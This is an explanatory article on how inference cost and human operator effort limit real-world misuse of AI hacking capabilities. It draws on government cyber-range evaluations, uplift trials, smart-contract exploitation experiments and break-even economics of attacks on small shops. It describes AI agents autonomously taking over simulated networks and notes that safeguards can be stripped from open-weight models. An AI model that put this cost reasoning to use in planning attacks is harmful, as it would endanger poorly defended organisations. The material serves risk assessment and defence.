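# Inference cost and operator effort as limits on real-world use of dangerous AI capabilities

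## What separates a capability shown in a test from its use for harm?

Inference cost and operator effort are two practical limits on the use of artificial intelligence for harm. Inference is running a trained AI model to get output, and someone has to pay for the computing each time. Operator effort is the time and skill still required from the person or group directing an operation when an AI system does part of the work. Governments and AI companies now test whether models can help with, or carry out, parts of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. A high score shows that a model can do a task under the tester's conditions. Whether anyone then uses that capability against a real victim depends partly on the money and effort required, and researchers disagree about how much protection these limits give.

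### A simulated network and a real shop

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under set conditions, such as a fixed budget and a simulated target. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* breaks a test into a task with defined criteria for success, a number of attempts, and a grader that checks the result. In the tests most relevant here, the model works as an agent, which means it takes many steps towards a goal, uses software tools and reacts to the results.

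The model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. In the loop Rescorla (2026) describes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the harness sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with structured text that names a tool, the harness runs that tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an ordinary answer. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

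The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. The range had stronger security controls than an earlier one, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

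A criminal who reads this might want to break into a real shop's network, lock up its payment records and demand money. The criminal now knows that a model can find its way through a reasonably secure network, but still has to pick a shop and obtain a model that will cooperate. The ranges AISI described in July 2026 also gave the attacker some network access at the start, and had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off an alarm. Even after a successful break-in, the owner may refuse to pay or may restore everything from a backup, and the criminal has to collect any money without being traced by the police.

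Some of these differences matter less for a small shop than for a bank, because the shop's network may well be small and weakly defended. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could at least attack company networks of that kind once someone had gained access to them.

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) explain the gap between a tested capability and its harmful use through the three parts of ordinary risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how bad the consequences will be. A capability test covers the first part and some of the second, since a more reliable method will attract more users. It doesn't show whether criminals would find the method worth adopting or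 how much damage would follow. Those questions require a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, with what resources, and how likely it is.

### The four costs

Computing is the easiest cost to see. Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. An agent that works for hours therefore keeps adding to the bill, even if it fails at its task. Rescorla puts the cost of training a model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Using a model is comparatively cheap, although the most capable ones need specialised hardware; the cheapest run on an ordinary laptop. Testers usually set a token budget, which limits how many tokens a model may use on one attempt, so their results apply to that level of spending.

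Unreliability is another obstacle. The same model with the same instructions may succeed on one run and fail on the next. This matters little when the operator can retry until one attempt works, but it matters a lot when every attempt must succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. At p = 0.75 and k = 3, these are about 98% and 42%.

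A criminal who can try one shop after another can tolerate many failures. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI models, considers a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts at $1 each. A success then costs about $100 on average, which many attackers can afford. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model fails because a given shop has no weakness it can exploit, they are not, and more attempts on that shop won't help. An intruder who must pass several stages of one guarded network without a slip needs a more reliable model.

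Integration work is the effort of connecting a model to tools, targets and infrastructure before anyone can use it. A criminal must build or obtain a harness, get access to a suitable model, and arrange accounts and servers that cannot be traced to them. Good integration also lowers later costs. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's best harness matched the success rate of a less refined one with about 13% of the tokens. Evaluators have the staff to do this sort of tuning. An unsophisticated attacker who cannot copy their harness will pay more per success than the test implies, as Irregular concedes, though a sophisticated one may pay less.

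The remaining factor is human expertise, the skill to steer the system, judge its output and turn a technical success into a gain. In hacking, a model may report a real software flaw that is of no use to the attacker. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, this can happen because the faulty code doesn't run in the version the victim has installed, the attacker's input never reaches it, or the flaw doesn't lead to anything valuable. A person or a better model has to pick out the useful findings. Integration and expertise make up most of operator effort, but unreliability adds to it because a person may have to check the output and restart failed runs.

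An operator who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. Money, for example, can buy skill. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) describes illegal online markets where criminals buy tools and services, and commercial suppliers that sell them to states without developed programmes of their own. A harness built by one skilled person can serve many unskilled customers.

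Making one step of an operation cheaper may also change very little if another step is the bottleneck, the one that limits the whole operation. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. Language models made these messages almost free to write from late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another count fell suddenly that year, which the group that kept it attributed to the closure of a service giving away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. They acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools, and the figures, which end in 2024, are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

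Researchers try to measure uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means they have. An attacker already has search engines, off-the-shelf hacking tools and people for hire. A model that only matches these adds little, even if it scores highly on a test. Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who do not. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial of this kind, which AISI commissioned, with 157 participants.

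### Different attackers, different limits

A sum that stops one attacker can be trivial to another. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security classifies attackers mainly by motive, and an attacker's motive largely determines which costs limit them.

- Profit-seeking criminals need an attack to bring in more than it costs. They can usually choose among victims, so they tolerate a high failure rate and move on.
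- States pursue geopolitical aims and often have money, staff and patience. What they may lack is room for error. Irregular points out that when a state goes after one specific, well-guarded system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a political incident, and the chance of success in a few tries then matters more than the price of computing.
- Ideological groups, from activist hackers to terrorists, do not need a profit and may accept a loss that would put a criminal off. They tend to have less skill than states or organised crime and to rely on widely available tools.
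- Lone individuals, such as thrill-seekers or people with a grudge, have the least money and the fewest colleagues. Expertise and integration work are likely to stop them well before the token bill does. A disgruntled employee is an exception in one respect, since access to the network comes with the job.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang's survey of twelve AI developers' safety policies found that many omit most of these. Some refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several describe no actor at all. The company Magic was unusually specific, describing a hacker who is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.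 An older RAND scheme that Zhang cites defines an opportunistic professional as one person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A test that allows one attempt in effect assumes a different attacker from a test that allows a hundred, so readers can't tell which test is appropriate without a description of the attacker.

Inference costs and operator effort can prevent an attack, delay it, reduce its scale or shift it to another target. The criminal may give up if the shop is worth less than the money and effort required, or wait until prices fall or someone sells a ready-made harness. The criminal may also attack only five shops a month, where free computing and no supervision would have allowed five hundred. Or the criminal may choose the shop next door, which has weaker security and a less attentive owner, in which case the first shop is safer but the street as a whole is not. Delay has some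 value because it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between when defenders know of a capability and when malicious users can readily employ it.

### The dispute over what tests reveal

One side holds that capability tests overstate the danger because they leave out much of the money and effort that real use takes. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue this for hacking. They judged chatbots only a moderate risk as hacking assistants, even though the models complied with about nine in ten of their requests, because the help sped up people who already had the skills and did little for complete novices. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they noted that AI agents then often took "immense skill to build". Part of this argument is now out of date, because models can work through a whole simulated network alone. The part about infrastructure,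 victims and payment is much less dated. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, likewise says that testers are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

Others argue that the costs are small or falling, and that tests run on small budgets understate the danger. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate models' peak abilities because it does not spend the maximum on inference, does not always build a special harness, and often cannot train a model further. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI researchers found that without a cap on tokens, success rates would rise too high for one of their standard measures to work. Rescorla adds that attackers can turn to open-weight models, whose parameters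 anyone can download, run and alter. Users can strip out the safeguards with little loss of ability, though they must supply their own computing and accept somewhat weaker results.

The two sides are partly pointing to different omissions, and both can be right about the same test. A simulated break-in is too easy when it leaves out defenders and too hard when it caps tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a model may score too high because the test questions were in its training data, or too low because it got stuck where a human partner could easily have helped. Nobody has a general method for working out the net effect of these errors. The disagreement is about how much money and effort the tests leave out, relative to what an attacker stands to gain, and how fast those requirements are shrinking. Observing real attacks should help, but incident reports rarely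 allow anyone to say with confidence that AI made the difference.

People also disagree about what tests are for. A critic of cost-based reasoning can accept that an attack is impractical today and still want to know whether a model is capable of it, because a change in price or tools could make it practical with little warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers with limited time have to set priorities somehow.

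The barriers between a test result and real harm may well differ between fields. A cyberattack can take place entirely in software, so a capable agent could in principle carry out every step, and the main remaining obstacle may be the cost of another attempt. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the uplift in biology as large for information but low and uncertain for the full chain of steps, and Rescorla first asks whether knowledge is the limiting factor at all. In influence operations, text and images cost almost nothing to produce and an operator can post them through existing channels, but a post achieves nothing if nobody reads or believes it, and a grader can't check for a change in public opinion the way it can check for a break-in.

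## When does an attack repay its cost?

An attack made for profit repays its cost when the average gain per target, counting the targets that yield nothing, is larger than the average cost of trying. The expected profit per target is

pV − (c + wh) − F/N − expected penalty

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is the gain from a success and c is the computing cost of one attempt. The operator spends h hours on each target, and each hour is worth w. F is the fixed cost of setting up the operation, which is spread over N targets. The expected penalty is the average over many attempts, equal to the chance that an attempt leads to arrest multiplied by what the attacker would then lose.

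Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack many small online shops. 8% of attempts succeed, each success brings in $200, and each attempt costs $4 in computing. Leaving aside set-up costs and penalties, an attempt brings in an average of 0.08 × $200 = $16, for an expected profit of $12 per shop. Now suppose someone whose time is worth $60 an hour has to spend ten minutes on each shop, checking the agent's reports and restarting it when it gets stuck. That work costs $10 and cuts the expected profit to $2. If it takes twenty minutes, the criminal loses an average of $8 per shop.

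The criminal needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, or 12.5 in this example. Each attempt costs c + wh, so a success costs (c + wh)/p on average. The attack breaks even when this cost equals V, which happens when the success rate p is (c + wh)/V.

| Human work per shop | Cost per attempt | Expected profit per shop | Cost per success | Success rate needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
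| None | $4 | $12 | $50 | 2% |
| 10 minutes | $14 | $2 | $175 | 7% |
| 20 minutes | $24 | −$8 | $300 | 12% |

A cost of $50 per success is realistic. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) gives roughly that figure for some real break-ins.

Labour can cost more than tokens. If each shop takes ten minutes of work, free computing would lower the cost per success from $175 to $125, while removing the work would lower it to $50. Computing would make up a larger share of the cost for an agent that ran unattended for days against one large network.

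The cost also depends on when the criminal does the work. Spending ten minutes on every shop adds $125 to the cost of a success, while spending ten minutes on only the shops where the agent got in adds $10. A criminal who could leave the agent alone until it got in could spend two and a half hours on each successful break-in before the profit ran out. This depends on the agent recognising its own successes, because a criminal who has to investigate many false reports is again spending time on failures.

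The value of an operator's time depends on what else the operator could be doing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a rough estimate of earnings in a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data and demands payment. It assumes that a gang of ten people makes 200 attacks a year, succeeds in 6.4% of them and collects $165,000 each time. That comes to about $2.1 million a year, which leaves perhaps $150,000 a person after the gang has paid its software supplier and other costs. The paper compares this income with a salary of about $30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia, and describes it as unexceptional by the standards of western Europe or the United States. The same crime may therefore be worth a programmer's time in some countries but not in others.

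If each member of the gang works 2,000 hours a year, each attack takes about 100 hours of labour. Even at the Russian salary, that labour costs $1,500, and a $100 computing bill would add little to it.

### Why most people escape attack

Economists of cybercrime did calculations like these long before criminals had language models. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asked why so few of the internet's nearly two billion users were harmed each year when so many neglected basic security. In the standard threat model at the time, one user faced one determined attacker who would keep trying until something worked. Herley later pointed out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that there are far too few attackers for every user to have one.

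Herley distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones by how their costs grow. A targeted attack takes work on each victim, so reaching twice as many people costs twice as much, whereas in a scalable attack such as spam it costs much less than that. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, it also cost $2,800, which would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 targets.

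A higher success rate makes up for very little of the targeted attacker's disadvantage in reach. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for a personalised one. That is 4.5 times the success rate, but the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people. The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims with far more to steal. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull up the average, and most of the population isn't worth an hour of an attacker's time.

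The spam figures also imply a limit on what a mass attacker can spend on improving each message. Even if personal details made the emails 4.5 times as effective, adding them would raise profits only if it cost less than 0.002 to 0.003 cents per email. At $1 per million tokens, a language model that writes 200 tokens for each email would cost 0.02 cents per email, several times that limit. AI-written messages make more sense in frauds where a larger share of recipients respond or each victim loses more.

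In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning to weaknesses that look easy to exploit. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who learns the name will occasionally get into a bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. If an attacker can't tell which victims would be profitable, the attack has to be profitable on average across everyone targeted.

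Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates the cost of that ignorance. The scammer sends the first email almost for free, but then has to correspond at length with everyone who replies. Those who reply but later back out, whom Herley calls false positives, take up time and pay nothing. If an attack costs C and a good target brings a net gain of G, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of good targets is above C/(G + C). This is the same break-even success rate as in the shop example, since G is V minus the cost. If one person in a hundred is a good target, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

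Scammers send absurd emails because it saves them time. A story about a stolen Nigerian fortune puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to send money. The scammer gets fewer replies but wastes less time on people who would never send any.

A shortage of good targets also hurts the attacker more than proportionally. In one of Herley's examples, the net gain is nine times the cost, and the attacker can guess fairly well who will pay. When the share of good targets drops from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number of victims falls almost 24-fold, because only the most likely prospects are still worth attacking. The attacker needs many examples of past victims to learn to guess better, but has few when victims are rare.

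Attackers also have to turn access into money, which *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* shows can be hard even with stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits theft much more than the supply of passwords does, and an AI that stole passwords faster would do little to increase theft.

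That part of the argument is out of date, because ransomware makes the victim pay the criminal directly. Herley's article estimated the yearly revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites Chainalysis figures that put ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The condition for profit has not changed, but the gain from a successful break-in can be much larger.

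### Does AI end attacker scarcity?

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the assumption that skilled attackers are too few to target most organisations. In Irregular's view, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the experts have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. Irregular argues that AI will remove this protection by making the hardest steps of an attack cheap enough to repeat across many targets. A model would only have to speed up the steps that now require a specialist, not carry out the whole attack.

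Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, reach a similar conclusion about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone think this neglect was a fairly reasonable bet in the past, because vulnerable companies far outnumbered the people trained to attack them.

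They expect AI to reduce the hours an attacker spends on each target, because the attacker can hand control to an agent. They also expect coaching from a model to reduce the training a newcomer needs, which is a large part of the set-up cost. AI may reduce the expected penalty too. Investigators often identify attackers by habits such as reusing the same malicious code or working at certain hours, and an agent needn't share its operator's habits.

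Set-up costs have protected obscure software in particular. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that attackers rarely target programs with few users. A usable flaw is probably much cheaper to find in a program with 10,000 users than in one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. In the shop example, with $6,000 of set-up costs and a profit of $12 per shop, the criminal has to attack 500 shops to break even. If AI cut the set-up cost to $600, 50 shops would be enough, and a program used by only a few hundred shops would become worth attacking.

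*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures and false output hardly limit an attacker who wants the largest total profit from many different victims, because even a low success rate pays at a large enough scale. This is true only if the average attempt brings in more than the attacker spends on it. In that case, scale helps cover fixed costs and evens out bad luck. But if a break-in brings in $200 and one attempt in 200 works, the average attempt brings in $1. An attacker who spends $4 on each attempt then loses an average of $3 per attempt, and attacking more victims increases the total loss.

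Zhuo and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that attackers will be slow to adopt AI agents. On this view, agents are unpredictable, costly and prone to failure, while real intrusions require stealth and discipline. A clumsy attempt raises the expected penalty, because it can leave evidence for the police. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits and other attack tools were unreliable at first and still made money, and that criminals can automate part of an attack and do the rest themselves.

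The reply seems right for crimes that can be repeated against many small, poorly defended victims, but it is much weaker for an intrusion into one guarded network. The small organisations that a shortage of attackers used to protect therefore have the most reason to worry about cheap, unreliable agents.

Falling prices may also limit such attacks. Herley observed in 2010 that mass attacks drive down the price of what they produce. Hijacked computers lost value as criminals collected more of them, and so did stolen bank logins, because there were too few mules to empty the accounts. If AI agents break into thousands of small firms, the price of stolen access may fall in the same way, taking V below $200. Ransom is less exposed to this because the buyer is the victim, who wants its own files back.

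Better defences can have mixed results too. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models attackers of mobile networks who, like the criminal in the shop example, must cover a fixed development cost and an expected penalty. Defences that make the known routes less rewarding cause less capable attackers to quit, but they give a skilled attacker who remains more reason to look for a new route. AI may make that search cheaper.

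Neither Irregular nor Murphy and Stone measured how many small organisations expert attackers pass over, or how that number has changed. Irregular's evidence is that models are getting better at difficult hacking tasks in its own tests, and the company sells such tests. The economic argument is plausible, but how far it applies depends on how often attacks succeed, how much attackers gain and how much human work is needed.

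### An experiment close to break-even

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured several of these quantities in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in December 2025. They studied smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The code of many such contracts is public, and a flaw may let an attacker withdraw the money directly. They are therefore unusually convenient targets, since the thief doesn't have to negotiate with a victim or use a money mule. Researchers can also estimate the dollar value of a theft by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain, as this team did.

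The team began with 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain between April and October 2025. It kept those that issued a standard kind of token, had recent trades, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available in the markets for their tokens. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each made one attempt on every contract. Each agent found two new flaws and exploited them for $3,694 in simulated revenue.

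The GPT-5 agent, the cheaper of the two to run, cost $3,476 in computing. Each attempt cost $1.22 on average and about 0.07% succeeded, so the cost per success was $1,738. The average success brought in $1,847, leaving a profit of $109.

The profit averaged about 8 cents per contract attacked, which at $60 an hour pays for less than five seconds of human work. The total profit of $218 would pay for less than four hours, and the calculation leaves out the time the researchers spent building the harness and choosing the contracts. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could earn back its computing cost, but a criminal who had to do the researchers' work for this one scan would very probably have lost money. Someone who reused the harness for many scans might not lose money.

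Two successes are also very few to base an average on. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, and without it the run would have lost more than $2,000. The same flaw could have yielded almost $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. There was also competition for the money. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000. An unknown white-hat hacker rescued the money exposed by the larger one.

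Nearly all of the computing cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing, which are false positives in Herley's sense. Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to screen out more of these contracts in advance, so they treat their cost per success as a rough upper bound. Falling token use should reduce the cost per success further.

A separate part of the project used 405 contracts that thieves had already robbed, and it shows that the gain from a successful attack depends on the model. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by finding more places where the same flaw applied. A pass-or-fail test would score the two models equally. The results can't give a profit figure, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which contracts had flaws.

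*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for the attacker. Five agents each had six hours to attack contracts from each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable theft. The best agent had scored 61.1% on the prepared tasks of EVMBench, an existing test. On the real incidents, the agents spent most of their time reading code, gave up after failed transactions or couldn't combine the several steps the theft required.

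This result is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic project, where three models together exploited 19 of 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The contracts, tools and number of attempts all differed, and any of these could explain much of the gap. The two new flaws in the Anthropic experiment were simple programming mistakes in small contracts. Agents from that period could evidently make a little money from neglected code, but their success on harder targets depended heavily on the set-up. Developers have since released much stronger models, so neither success rate is a good estimate of how often an attacker would succeed today.

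### Attackers who do not need a profit

The break-even condition doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* restricts it to financial crime and notes that many other attackers have achieved their goal once they get in. Someone who wants to deface a website or embarrass a celebrity doesn't need to sell anything or recruit money mules. The people who broke into the journalist Mat Honan's accounts spent several hours doing so and wiped several of his devices, though they could hardly have made money from what they obtained.

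An attack can cause far more harm than the attacker earns from it. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Investigators attributed the attack to North Korea, and its purpose is still unclear.

Attackers who do not seek a profit still have limited money and time. A budget of B pays for B/(c + wh) attempts, so the average number of successes is B divided by the cost per success. In the shop example with ten minutes of work per attempt, an activist with $1,000 could make 71 attempts and would expect to get into five or six shops. If volunteers worked for free, the same budget would cover 250 attempts, but the group would need about 42 hours of their time.

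When successes are rare, an attacker with a small budget can run out of money before the first one, even if the attack would be very profitable in the long run. Herley (2012) considers an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. The money pays for 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that all of them fail. If the cost of an attempt fell to $2, the same budget would pay for 5,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail would drop below 1%.

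## How much computing does an AI-run attack need, and what does it cost?

In the shop example, each attempt cost the criminal $4 in computing. In practice, the operator decides how much to spend. Letting an agent run for longer or try again after it fails costs more but raises the chance of success. In AISI's tests, long attempts to take over a simulated company network have cost as little as about a dollar and, on the most plausible estimate, as much as a few hundred dollars, though the cheapest models never completed the takeover.

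### Longer attempts and repeated attempts

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes two ways to use a larger token budget. An operator can put all the tokens into one long attempt, which gives the agent time to explore and to notice and correct its mistakes, or split them among several shorter attempts, any one of which may succeed.

Until late 2025, giving AI agents longer attempts at hacking tests achieved little. Agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so they wasted most of the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the loop between the model and its tools.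 A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's harness condensed the record of earlier work to make it fit.

More tokens helped both older and newer models, but they helped the newer ones more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness, and it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely.

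The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of a little over four and a half doublings. Doubling the budget from 2 million tokens takes 2 million more, while getting about the same gain by doubling from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million more.

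Longer attempts can therefore be less efficient. If every attempt uses its whole token budget, a success in AISI's illustration takes an average of 40 million tokens with the short attempts and about 167 million with the long ones. The second figure is somewhat too high, because an agent that succeeds early stops using tokens, but making many short attempts would probably still take fewer tokens per success.

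This only works on tasks that a short attempt can finish. A success rate averaged over many tasks hides this limit, since short attempts may often solve the easy tasks but never the hard ones. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell as the budget grew and then rose. Agents almost never succeeded on very small budgets, while very large budgets let them keep spending after a fatal mistake or on a problem they could not solve.

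Repeated attempts can turn a mediocre success rate into a high one. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. With a 10% success rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

These figures are less certain than they look. When a tester sees three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten attempts would give only about an even chance of at least one success.

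Retries also help less when some networks have no weakness that the model can exploit. If it can always break into 30% of networks and never into the rest, ten attempts on a randomly chosen network still succeed only 30% of the time. The programmer antirez similarly argues that enough computing will not find every software flaw, because repeated runs eventually exhaust the approaches a model can think of, and after that only a better model helps. Antirez's example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises from several errors in combination. Weaker models sometimes reported one of the errors, but in antirez's trials they did not understand how the errors fitted together, and more attempts would not have changed that.

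One attempt can also affect the next. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made on the same target. But on a guarded network, a failed attempt can make the next one harder.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. It compared 78 of its own hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For each task, AISI used the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, so that wasteful agents would not distort the result.

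Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, it needs about 1.6 times as many tokens at a power of 0.7 and twice as many at 1.0. Individual tasks varied a good deal around this trend. AISI also gives round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are best taken as rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the fitted power law. Even at a power of 1.0, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

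If longer tasks need more tokens, a test with a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time of the July 2026 study, the same increase in tokens raised the horizon from about two hours to 14. In both cases, the models could handle tasks six or seven times as long with 20 times as many tokens. An attacker who can spend more on tokens than the tester therefore gets a noticeably more capable tool from the same model.

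Testing with small token budgets also understates progress from one model to the next, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

More computing helps only on some tasks. On a set of healthcare questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. Hacking is well suited to such checks because the agent can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked.

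### A 32-step attack

Most hacking tests consist of one self-contained problem. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The range has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Each agent gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI counts how many steps it completes. No model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An operator who split 100 million tokens into four attempts of 25 million would therefore have completed no attacks, while using them all in one attempt with the best models gave a reasonable chance of finishing.

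In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight.

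| Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the range, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of their ten attempts. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit in April, so a larger budget might have produced more completions. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

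AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model with a June 2026 model from Anthropic on three ranges with stronger security. The two models performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest range.

Two OpenAI models solved the remaining range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for the newer model. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve the range in any of AISI's attempts. Retries would therefore have wasted money with Sol and were unnecessary with the newer model. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the speed of the progress surprised AISI.

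### $12,500 or $85?

AISI published its April results without a price. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, gave the first widely discussed estimate, which was $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten attempts. Breunig used the figure to argue that security was becoming a spending race between attackers and defenders. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced attempts of the same length by other models at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight.

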